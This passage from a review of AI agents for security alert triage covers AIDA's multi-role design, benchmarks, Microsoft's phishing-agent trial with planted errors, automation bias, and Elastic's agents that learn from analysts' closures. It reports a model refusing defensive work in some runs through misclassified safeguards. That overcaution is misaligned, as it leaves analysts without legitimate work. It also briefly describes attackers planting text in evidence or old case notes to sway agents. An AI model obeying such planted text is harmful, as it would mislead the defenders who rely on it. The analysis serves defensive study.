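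From these findings, Tsegai and colleagues designed a new method called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis). It divides the work among three separately prompted language-model roles, the Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge, and a piece of ordinary software, the Executor. An investigation runs as follows:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The Executor runs them and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
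2. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict, with a confidence level and references to the evidence. If it has used up its searches, it must propose a verdict from what it has.
3. The Adversary receives the alert, the proposed verdict and the evidence, but none of the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict, or that some specific missing information could change it.
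4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It closes the alert, escalates it, or names the missing information and sends the case back to the first step. There can be three rounds at most.

Everything goes into a ledger that the roles can add to but not delete from. An analyst can later see what the searches found, what the Strategist proposed and why the Judge agreed or disagreed.

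The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate. It can close if it has either evidence of a harmless explanation for the activity or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. Under its instructions, finding no related threats in the searches isn't enough by itself to close.

One alert in the test concerned an employee who logged in to an email account from inside the company network. The Strategist found seven such logins in three minutes and proposed, with 95% confidence, that this was an attack. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

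The standard for escalation is hard to reconcile with the cost rule, which can send an alert to an analyst even without concrete evidence of an attack. AIDA also has no verdict for undecided cases, so in the last round the Judge must either close or escalate on the evidence it has.

Agents that are allowed to answer "uncertain" may overuse that verdict. In the small experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues, which allowed it, GPT-5-mini labeled all 100 runs on the attack logs malicious and all 100 runs on the harmless logs uncertain. If uncertain alerts go to analysts, that agent misses no attacks but saves them no work. With the same instructions, Claude 3 Haiku closed 89% of the harmless runs and none of the attack runs. How much evidence an agent needs before it closes an alert thus depends heavily on the model as well as on the instructions.

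### Which parts of AIDA helped

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, a false-negative rate of 3.1%. Its investigation load was 18.4%, higher than the other methods' but close to the minimum of 18.0%, the share of alerts that were attacks. Its closures were correct 99.3% of the time. It also caught 23 of the 26 attacks that all five other methods missed.

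AIDA ran an average of 4.79 searches before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. For every attack alert, at least one search returned records before the verdict.

The separate review contributed less to the low miss rate than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time, a far better record than self-review had, but in each case it closed a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed escalating. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had proposed closing, so the Strategist must have proposed escalating all 218 attacks that AIDA caught. The Judge also never asked for a second round in this test.

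Tsegai and colleagues removed the roles one at a time on a smaller set of 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

| Who makes the final decision | Attacks caught, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Adversary, after the Strategist | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
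| Judge, without an Adversary | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| Judge, with an Adversary (full AIDA) | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full AIDA system, using less than a fifth of the tokens. With the Adversary, the system raised three fewer false alarms but missed two more attacks, which is a net loss if a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. These differences are small enough to be chance. Only the version in which the Adversary made the final decision had a significantly lower F1 score than full AIDA. That result supports giving the decision to a role that did not write the objection, but the value of having an Adversary at all remains unproven.

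Much of the improvement over the five earlier methods probably comes from how the Strategist works. Its instructions describe closing as the riskier decision and tell it to try other search terms and time windows when a search finds little. They also warn that, for scans and other one-step events, the alert text may be the only sign of an attack. The Executor's records help too, because they distinguish an empty search from a failed one. None of the ablations removes these features, so the experiments don't show how much each contributes. A SOC that wants to test the idea with little effort could start with the instructions and add a separate judge if there are too many false alarms.

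### How far the result carries

The attack alerts in the main test were unusually uniform. An attacker guessing the names of directories on a web server produced 126 of the 225 alerts, and a scan of WordPress, a program for running websites, produced 94. Three came from scanning for services and two from an attempt to gain administrator rights. AIDA missed all three service scans and one of the last two alerts. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but these results give little reassurance about attacks other than web scanning.

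The sample can't establish how well AIDA separates attacks from harmless activity that looks similar, because two detection rules for web server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have beaten AIDA on every measure, missing five attacks (2.2%) with no false alarms and a load of 17.6%. The same playbook would not work in a SOC where ordinary visitors trigger those rules all day.

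AIDA also had an advantage over the other methods because its designers had studied those methods' mistakes on these same alerts. The designers tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recorded attack and did not change the instructions afterward.

A second test used a different recording, with a malicious upload, password cracking and data theft. The recording contained 337 alerts, 20 of them from the attack. AIDA caught 19 and raised two false alarms. This is better evidence that the design works on other attacks, although the recording comes from the same collection and the test did not compare AIDA with the other five methods.

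The one attack it missed there shows a weakness that separate review can't fix. The Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once in a long series of guesses. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles agreed to close it. The Adversary can't run searches, so it can help only if it detects that something is missing.

Some log lines don't contain enough information to identify an attack. Three of AIDA's seven misses in the main test involved log lines identical to harmless ones apart from the time and process number. To tell them apart, an agent would need other evidence, such as surrounding events, a maintenance schedule or knowledge of what the machine is for.

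The choice of model also matters. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the 300-alert set, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, matched GPT-4.1's results. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 attacks, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5. Extra rounds corrected 18 of its verdicts but made 33 correct ones wrong.

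Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work for analysts at a SOC's scale. AIDA raised 12 false alarms on 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, if a SOC had 100,000 alerts and 10 were attacks, analysts would receive nearly 1,200 harmless ones. Investigating all 100,000 would cost about $11,000 at the reported price of about 11 cents per alert.

### Giving the agent evidence or a fixed role

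Agents miss far fewer attacks when someone else has already selected the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, a benchmark that gives the agent an alert and a file of the network traffic around it. The agent can analyze the file with any tools it chooses, but it doesn't have to decide which part of the company's logs to search.

On 50 attack alerts and 50 harmless ones, OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 48 attacks and raised no false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught all 50 attacks and raised four false alarms. On a second, smaller set, each model caught four of five attacks. One would expect this contrast with ALERT-BENCH if finding the evidence is the hard part. But the comparison is imperfect because these models are newer than GPT-4.1 and half the alerts in the larger set were attacks. The larger set's harmless and malicious traffic also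 came from separate recordings, so an agent could give the right answer by judging the file as a whole.

SIABench's longer investigations were much harder. Across 25 incidents with 229 questions in total, Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident, but it got every question right in only 8 incidents. Jajodia and colleagues traced many of the weaker models' failures to shallow investigation: the models relied on obvious keywords and didn't try another line of analysis. For GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the main causes were faulty commands and early mistakes that led to wrong answers later. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious document from the traffic can't answer any question about what the document did.

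Another approach is to tell the agent which checks to make. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) describe a system that sends each alert to one or more of seven specialized workflows, for cases such as unusual logins or newly created accounts. Separate agents gather the evidence for each workflow, and a final agent writes the report. If any workflow finds grounds for escalation, the system escalates the alert. It treats travel as impossible when two logins are more than 500 miles apart and too close together in time for the trip, so it would presumably escalate the logins from Norway and Brazil even if the employee was using a VPN.

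The results in ALERT-BENCH give some idea of what an "escalate if any" rule can achieve. The five earlier methods often missed different attacks. Running all five and escalating every alert that at least one flagged for escalation would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks, reducing the false-negative rate to 11.6%. The load would have risen to 27.4%, because analysts would also have received 143 harmless alerts.

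Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from working SOCs, so their data are more realistic than those of the other benchmarks. CORTEX achieved an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. It took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single agent took 45 seconds, and it used nearly six times as many tokens.

The paper also reports that false positives fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but its main results don't include a false-negative rate. Its definition of the false-positive rate is also confusing because it refers to "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which would be wrong closures, not false alarms. A SOC therefore can't tell from these results how many attacks CORTEX would close.

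Attackers can write text that agents read as evidence. Wei and colleagues list this among CORTEX's weaknesses. Tsegai and colleagues warn that AIDA may also decide wrongly when someone has influenced the evidence. They recommend using AIDA to assist analysts, with people reviewing high-impact decisions.

### Results with newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the miss rates in ALERT-BENCH may overstate the problem for newer models. In ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4.1 had an average reward of 0.338, compared with 0.582 for GPT-5.1 and 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that searches logs much better should get fewer empty results, but the benchmark doesn't show whether it would treat them more cautiously.

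Models from mid-2026 do very well when an investigation comes with questions to guide it. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested them on a public investigation contest from the software company Splunk. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

The contest gives the agent a lot of help. Its questions indicate what to look for, 23 of the 31 came with background from earlier questions, and the agent got a hint after a wrong answer. The data have also been public since 2017. When Kassianik and colleagues took away the tools, some models could still answer many of the questions, presumably from memory. The scores therefore overstate the models' skill at investigation.

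Their results agree with ALERT-BENCH's on one point, that more searching doesn't mean better performance. Fable 5 made 309 tool calls in the whole test. DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 73.0% of the points, and doubling its budget raised that only to 73.9%. Fable 5 also refused to continue in 5 of its 93 runs, apparently because its safeguards misclassified defensive work as misuse. A SOC would have to make sure that any alert an agent refuses to investigate goes to a person.

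On SecIT Bench, the software company Cribl's test of IT and security investigations, Grok-4.6 satisfied 80.7% of the diagnostic conditions, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.

Agents do far worse when they have no alert or question to start from. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, gave agents databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to find the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of them on average. None of the five models in the paper met the passing standard, which was to find at least half the malicious events for every type of attacker activity. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, reports that every model in a larger group of 11 also failed, and says that the security company Simbian made the benchmark.

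The 3.8% is a share of events, and one attack can produce many of them, so an agent that escalated only a few might still alert the analysts in time but score badly. The task is also threat hunting, which senior analysts do in most SOCs. A triage agent at least knows which event set off the alert, though it must still decide where else to look. Neither Splunk's contest nor Simbian's benchmark counts how many real alerts a model closes, so neither can show whether the stronger models of 2026 still treat an empty search as a sign that an alert is harmless.

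## Experiments on what analysts do with an agent's verdict

Benchmarks test an agent on its own, but in a SOC an analyst often reads the agent's verdict before deciding, and the verdict can improve or worsen that decision. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured both effects on professional analysts. Those who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack nearly three times as often as those who saw no verdict.

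### How Microsoft tested its phishing agent

Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. The agent judges emails that employees report as suspicious. In the trial, 167 outside analysts each worked through 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. For each email, they could open screenshots, the text, a list of links and safe copies of attachments. They then answered "malicious" or "not malicious" and couldn't go back.

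Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- Control (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- Aware (56 people) saw the emails that the agent called malicious first. Each email came with the agent's verdict and a short explanation.
- Blind (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

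The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. Each queue held one harmless email labeled malicious and one phishing email labeled not malicious. The phishing email carried an explanation suited to a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the agent's explanation for a genuine one. The other 23 verdicts, 4 malicious and 19 not malicious, were correct.

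Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and the verdicts in the queue matched those rates exactly. Participants who worked honestly earned $35 to $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. They received four points for catching a phishing email and one point for correctly clearing a harmless email.

### Where the productivity gain comes from

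The headline result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but Bono calculated this for a workflow that nobody in the trial used. The Aware group judged all 25 emails, and the calculation included only their work on the ones the agent had called malicious, as if the agent had closed the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the agent makes no errors and that 11.8% of emails are malicious, as in the original collection. At that rate, a Control analyst has to open eight or nine emails to come across a malicious one, which takes about 20 minutes, while an analyst who receives only malicious emails needs about three minutes for each. If 20% of emails are malicious and the agent makes the planted errors, the gain falls to a factor of 3.1.

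Bono repeated the calculation for the Blind group and found that the verdicts and explanations accounted for 17% of the gain. In the introduction, Bono attributes the other 83% to the agent's ability to prioritize the queue, but the saving comes from not reading the emails at the end of it. Reordering emails saves little time if the analyst still reads them all. The Aware group took about 50 minutes for the whole queue and the Control group about 57, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but nobody could open and judge 25 emails in under a minute.)

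Some of the gain in accuracy is also built into the method. With a perfect agent, the analysts' F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.93, partly because people can't raise false alarms about harmless emails that they never see. With an agent that missed one attack in five, the system caught 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for the Control group. Adjusting for the analysts' experience shrank the gap to four percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Bono concludes that the productivity gain doesn't reduce protection, but the data are also compatible with a loss of ten points.

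### False reassurance and false alarms

The trial's most useful result is about the emails the agent got wrong. The table shows how often analysts answered wrongly for each kind of email.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers, verdict shown (Aware) | Wrong answers, no verdict (Control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
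| Malicious | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

The false "not malicious" verdict raised the share of missed attacks by 29 percentage points, from about 9 of 52 analysts in the Control group to about 26 of 56 in the Aware group. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 points, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

False "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference to analysts' errors, and Bono concludes that analysts do not accept the agent's malicious verdicts without checking them. The Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group, which suggests that a malicious verdict prompted a closer look. But each analyst saw only one harmless email labeled malicious, so the data would also fit an increase in errors of up to about 25 points.

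It was partly reasonable for the analysts to accept the false "not malicious" verdicts. They knew that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and the scoring favored answering "malicious" only if they thought the chance of an attack exceeded 20%. An analyst who trusted the 95% figure therefore needed fairly strong evidence to overrule the agent. The same deference would be a mistake in a SOC where a missed attack costs thousands of times as much as a review.

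The order of the emails may have contributed too. The Aware group always saw the mislabeled attack among the last 20 emails, 19 of which were harmless, while the Control group could see it at any point. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* similarly warns that sorting scans by the expected rate of cancer may unconsciously change how readily radiologists flag them. The Blind group saw the emails in the Aware group's order but without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. However, Bono compares only the Aware and Control groups on the planted errors.

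Sorting can also change how people choose to work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software that put scans the AI had tagged as normal in a separate tab to speed up reading. Some radiologists read all of those scans in one go, then switched to other software for the rest.

### Whether people should review benign verdicts

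Bono recommends that the agent close the emails it judges harmless without human review, as Microsoft's product already does. Bono argues that review takes time and adds little protection, because analysts are "likely to agree with the agent anyway". But analysts who saw the false verdict still caught 54% of the mislabeled attacks. If seeing the verdict makes the review worse, the SOC could hide the verdict instead of abandoning the review.

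Suppose an agent judges 400 emails harmless and is right about 95% of them, so 20 are attacks. The table applies the trial's error rates and average times to three ways of handling the 400 emails.

| | Close without review | Review with verdict shown | Review with verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 20 | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Harmless emails flagged, of 380 | 0 | 53 | 133 |
| Analysts' time | None | 12 hours | 16 hours |

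Hiding the verdict catches six more attacks for about four more hours of work. It takes less time per attack caught, just under an hour compared with nearly 70 minutes. But it also produces eight false alarms for every attack caught, which someone has to deal with.

The review work grows quickly as attacks become rarer. If 11.8% of reported emails are malicious and the agent still misses one attack in five, the 20 missed attacks are spread over about 750 emails. Reviewing those emails with the verdict hidden takes 30 hours. At the 0.01% rate of the large SOC mentioned earlier, the same agent would miss one attack in about 50,000 closures, which would take 2,000 hours to review at the same speed.

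Bono's figures are therefore a good reason not to review every benign verdict, but they don't justify reviewing none. A SOC can have analysts review a small random sample with the agent's verdict hidden, which is called a blind audit. It can also send analysts the closures with the weakest support, such as those an agent made after its searches found nothing.

The estimate of 17 attacks out of 20 is probably too high, because the mislabeled emails were attacks that the real agent had recognized, and an email that does fool the agent may be harder for people too. The estimate of 11 is also uncertain, because a real mistaken explanation could be more or less persuasive than a borrowed one. Each analyst saw only one mislabeled attack and was using the agent for the first time. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since its product closes these emails automatically.

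### Automation bias among experts

Studies in other fields have found larger effects, even among experts. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

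False alarms can mislead people as well, especially beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as normal without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way. Microsoft's result on false "malicious" verdicts may therefore not hold for a SOC's newest analysts.

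Some researchers attribute much of this bias to how the experiments recruited people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no automation bias in studies where experts did a task from their own work. The strongest evidence of bias came largely from online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy tasks. In Microsoft's trial, however, the agent still strongly influenced professionals doing a realistic task, although paying them for speed may have encouraged them to rely on it.

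### A favorable study without planted errors

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports more favorable results. The Alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people in security roles to investigate two alerts with or without an agent from Dropzone AI. One alert concerned unauthorized access to cloud storage, and the other a series of failed logins. The group with the agent finished the first investigation 45% faster and the second 61% faster.

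The accuracy results are harder to interpret. The Alliance reports that the group with the agent was 22% more accurate on one alert and 29% more accurate on the other. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracies of 97% with the agent and 86% without it on one alert, and 85% and 81% on the other, which are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. The larger figures may measure something else, since Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* page describes them as accuracy "in identifying required actions".

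Dropzone also had a stake in the outcome. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says in its press release that Dropzone, a corporate member, supported the project but had no influence on its content. Dropzone says the Alliance "partnered with" it.

The published results do support one benefit that Microsoft's trial didn't measure. Between the first alert and the second, the completeness of people's investigations fell by 29% without the agent and by 16% with it, so the agent may help tired analysts keep up their standards. But the results don't show what people did when the agent was wrong. Virtualization Review takes the two groups' similar confidence as a sign that the agent did not cause overreliance, but similar confidence can't establish that, because people who accept a wrong verdict may feel no more confident than people who reach their own.

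### Wording, confidence and explanations

A verdict's wording affects whether people accept it. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked non-experts to identify phishing emails or attacks in network traffic with help from a language model. In the phishing task, the odds that people followed the model's advice were nearly five times as high when it used definite wording, such as "This is a phishing email". The model may have used definite wording more often for easy emails, which would explain some of the difference, but people also followed confidently worded advice that was wrong.

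The advice still helped overall. Across both tasks, people corrected 28 wrong answers after good advice and abandoned 8 right answers after bad advice. They also ignored good advice 14 times. In the network traffic task, people found 75% of the attacks with the model's help and 59% without it, while the model alone found 50%. Everyone did that task alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

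Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, also found that people accepted assertive recommendations more readily, this time in a simulated SOC. Participants who saw a run of correct recommendations began to accept them almost automatically. Those who saw misleading ones early kept checking and overruling the tool even after it improved. The paper reports no effect sizes, so it is weak evidence, but it raises a concern about Microsoft's trial, which took analysts less than an hour. Analysts who work for months with an agent that is nearly always right might check its verdicts even less than those in the trial did.

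An explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Bono's planted errors came with explanations of this kind.

According to the research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch. For example, an analyst can verify a domain's registration date in seconds if the agent links to the record, but has little to check in "The sender's domain is consistent with a professional newsletter." *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who relied more on the AI tended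 to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that evidence makes people more critical.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways to explain a recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each triaged four simulated alerts with each type of explanation.

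| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Short written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Beginners tended to trust the written reasons too much. The last two displays did significantly better than the confidence bar or the written reasons alone, but the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the recommendations preliminary because the study was small. The study also had no group without AI and doesn't report separately how people did when the AI was wrong, so a display could have scored well just because it made people more likely to follow the AI's mostly correct advice.

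A confidence figure is also easy to misread without the escalation threshold. An analyst who sees a 10% chance of an attack may close the alert even when the cost rule calls for escalating it. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing the calibrated probability together with a recommendation based on that rule. They have designed a test of this display with 40 participants but have not yet run it.

### What an escalation should contain

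An escalation usually includes a summary of what the agent found, and that summary can be wrong. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, asked Google security analysts to compare summaries of 50 real incidents written by people and by Gemini 1.5 Flash. In 211 comparisons, the analysts found that the model's summary left out important details 35% of the time and contained factual errors 42% of the time. One summary implied that malware had been blocked before it could run, when its first stage had already run. Another didn't mention that there was no sign anyone had used an exposed key.

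The summaries were much better after analysts edited the model's drafts. Two other analysts preferred the edited versions in 77% of comparisons and the original human ones in 11%. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several analysts found the fact-checking tiring. Newer models probably make fewer such errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but an analyst reading an escalation still needs a way to detect them.

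Long explanations also create work. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes a study based on 32 interviews with security professionals, who now receive fewer cases but with dense supporting material, a burden the researcher calls "explanation load". Rastogi and colleagues suggest giving tier 1 analysts a short summary during triage and keeping technical detail available for tier 3.

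An escalation of the Brazil login based on these findings would start with the two login records and the account's usual devices and locations. It would link each statement to a log entry and avoid phrases such as "clearly malicious". It would list searches that found nothing, searches that failed and checks the agent didn't make, because a summary can read well without them. It would include evidence that would change the verdict, such as a record that the employee's VPN uses an address in Brazil. The agent's reasoning and full log would be available on request.

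Analysts also need to be able to ask an agent for more information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 3,090 questions that 45 SOC analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts mostly used the models to interpret data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. An escalation that lets them question the evidence fits this way of working better than a finished verdict with an "approve" button.

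### Judging before seeing the verdict

If a verdict can worsen an analyst's judgment, one remedy is to show it only after the analyst has given an answer. The research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* found that making people decide first reduces overreliance. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products. The summaries had more influence when people read them first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either order. Participants underestimated how much the summaries had affected them, so a SOC can't rely on its analysts to report whether the agent influenced them.

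Deciding first doesn't remove the bias completely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to agree with the AI on whether the share was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38. Those 38 cases are 7% of all assessments, which understates how often wrong AI estimates misled the experts, because the total includes cases where the AI was right.

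Hiding the verdict also deprives analysts of help when the agent is right. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw no verdict wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly, compared with 14% for those who saw it. Showing the verdict after the analyst has answered might recover some of this benefit, and a disagreement between analyst and agent would be a good reason for a second look. None of these experiments tested that sequence with professional analysts handling security alerts.

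The best current evidence suggests hiding benign verdicts until analysts have made their own judgment, since those verdicts caused the clearest harm in Microsoft's trial. Malicious verdicts seem safer to show to experienced analysts and may prompt them to look more carefully. The radiology results favor hiding malicious verdicts in the same way from beginners, and before any containment action that would disrupt someone's work. An analyst who misses an attack because the agent called it harmless may also confirm the wrong verdict as a correct answer for the agent to learn from.

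If a SOC hides only benign verdicts, analysts will soon realize that a case without a verdict is one the agent considered harmless. To prevent this, the SOC can also hide the verdicts on some cases the agent judged malicious, though this takes some extra work.

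## Deployed systems that learn from analysts' decisions

Several companies run triage systems that learn from how analysts close cases. Most of them also use those decisions to measure the system's accuracy. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict, the system learns the mistake and the company counts the verdict as correct.

### How Elastic's agents use last month's cases

Elastic runs its own security software in its SOC. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (2026) explains how the company rebuilt its triage agents after analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries. The verdicts had been right only about 60% of the time, and reading a wrong summary took longer than triaging the case by hand.

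The old agents saw the alert and the logs. In the new system, fixed queries first collect more background:

- the investigation guide that Elastic's engineers wrote for the detection rule;
- the user's job, and whether the user joined in the last 90 days or will leave in the next 90;
- the cases from the last 30 days that the same rule raised and analysts closed.

Each past case includes the closing reason the analyst chose, the analyst's explanation, and the agents' verdict and confidence. Analysts can also tick a box to mark the verdict as incorrect and describe what was wrong.

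Three agents then work in turn:

1. The Pattern Finder compares the new alert with the past cases. It reports what share of them were harmless, whether the activity is rare or common, and which cases involved exactly the same activity.
2. The investigation agent reads this report and the guide, runs its own queries and reaches a verdict.
3. The Summarizer writes up the result as a comment on the case and a Slack message.

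The system learns in the first step. Suppose the agents flagged the login from Brazil as suspicious, but the analyst closed the case as a false positive and noted that the employee's VPN has an address there. For the next 30 days, the Pattern Finder will read that note whenever the same rule raises an alert. Nobody has to retrain a model or edit the agents' instructions, so the correction takes effect with the next such alert.

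The Pattern Finder's instructions tell it to treat the analyst's closing reason and explanation as "the truth". It also reads the comments on old cases, which include the agents' own summaries, so it can treat a mistake in one summary as evidence in a later case.

The Pattern Finder has no tools, so injected text can't make it run a query or change a setting. Elastic says this ensures that injected text cannot override its behavior, but a sentence that an attacker planted in an old case could still distort its report. The investigation agent, which has tools, reads that report.

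An alert may also need escalating even when its rule has mostly produced false positives. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. If the other two were attacks, this history suggests a 4% chance that the next alert is an attack. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, then under the cost rule an alert should be escalated when the chance of an attack is above about 1%, so this history alone would not justify closing the next alert.

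### What the rise to 92% measures

Elastic reports that the new system raised the correctness of verdicts from 60% to 92% without a change of model. It calculates correctness by comparing the agents' verdict with the reason the analyst chose when closing the case, so the figure measures agreement with analysts.

The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the past cases, because Elastic added the investigation guides and the information about users in the same rebuild. The guides alone might explain much of the gain, since they tell the agent how to triage each type of alert.

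The analysts largely judged cases on their own when they ignored the summaries, but once the summaries improved, they began to double-check the summary and close the case right away. People who read a verdict are more likely to agree with it, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat even if the agents had not improved.

After these changes, Elastic added a Slack button labeled "Close Case: AI Correct". One click assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes and closes the case. The button may not have contributed to the rise, but it makes agreeing much easier than disagreeing. If the automatic notes go into the field for the analyst's explanation, the Pattern Finder will treat them as the truth even though no analyst wrote them.

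Elastic's SOC has since decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own. Maggie Musquez, an automation engineer at the company, explains the decision in a follow-up post listed in *Articles by Maggie Musquez* and breaks down the agents' accuracy at each confidence level. If accuracy again means agreement with analysts, a confidence level at which analysts tend to accept the agents' mistakes will look safe to automate. The SOC also has to mark these cases as closed by AI, or the agents may later mistake their own decisions for an analyst's.

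### How attacks become harmless precedents

Showing analysts an agent's wrong verdict can make them much more likely to miss an attack. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts missed 17% of the attacks that the agent had judged benign when they saw no verdict, and 46% when they saw the agent's verdict. The table applies these rates, and the trial's rates for harmless emails, to an example in which analysts review 1,000 alerts that an agent judged benign, 50 of which (5%) are attacks.

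| | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that analysts catch, of 50 | 41.5 | 27 |
| Logged error rate | 4.15% | 2.7% |
| Attacks recorded as benign | 8.5 | 23 |
| Harmless alerts wrongly flagged, of 950 | 332.5 | 133 |
| Analysts' agreement with the agent | 62.6% | 84.0% |

The logged error rate counts only the attacks that analysts catch, so it is too low in both columns. Showing analysts the verdict lowers it by another third, even though the agent is the same, and leaves the agent with 23 attacks recorded as "benign" precedents.

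Agreement rises by 21 percentage points for the same reason, so agreement can rise substantially with no improvement in the agent. This result does not show how much of Elastic's gain came from analysts reading the verdicts, because Elastic's figure also covers malicious verdicts and its analysts work with different evidence.

Hiding the verdict doesn't produce accurate labels either. Analysts would flag about 330 harmless alerts, and an agent that learned from those labels would escalate far too many alerts. A second analyst should check each disagreement before the SOC stores it as a correction.

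These rates come from emails with planted errors and may not apply to other alerts, because analysts may find a suspicious login or program easier or harder to judge.

The 23 attacks would make up only 2.7% of the alerts that the agent and the analysts both called benign, but an agent may make the same mistake repeatedly. Elastic's agents look up past cases one rule at a time, so if most of the 23 came from a single rule, that rule's history would make the attack look like routine activity.

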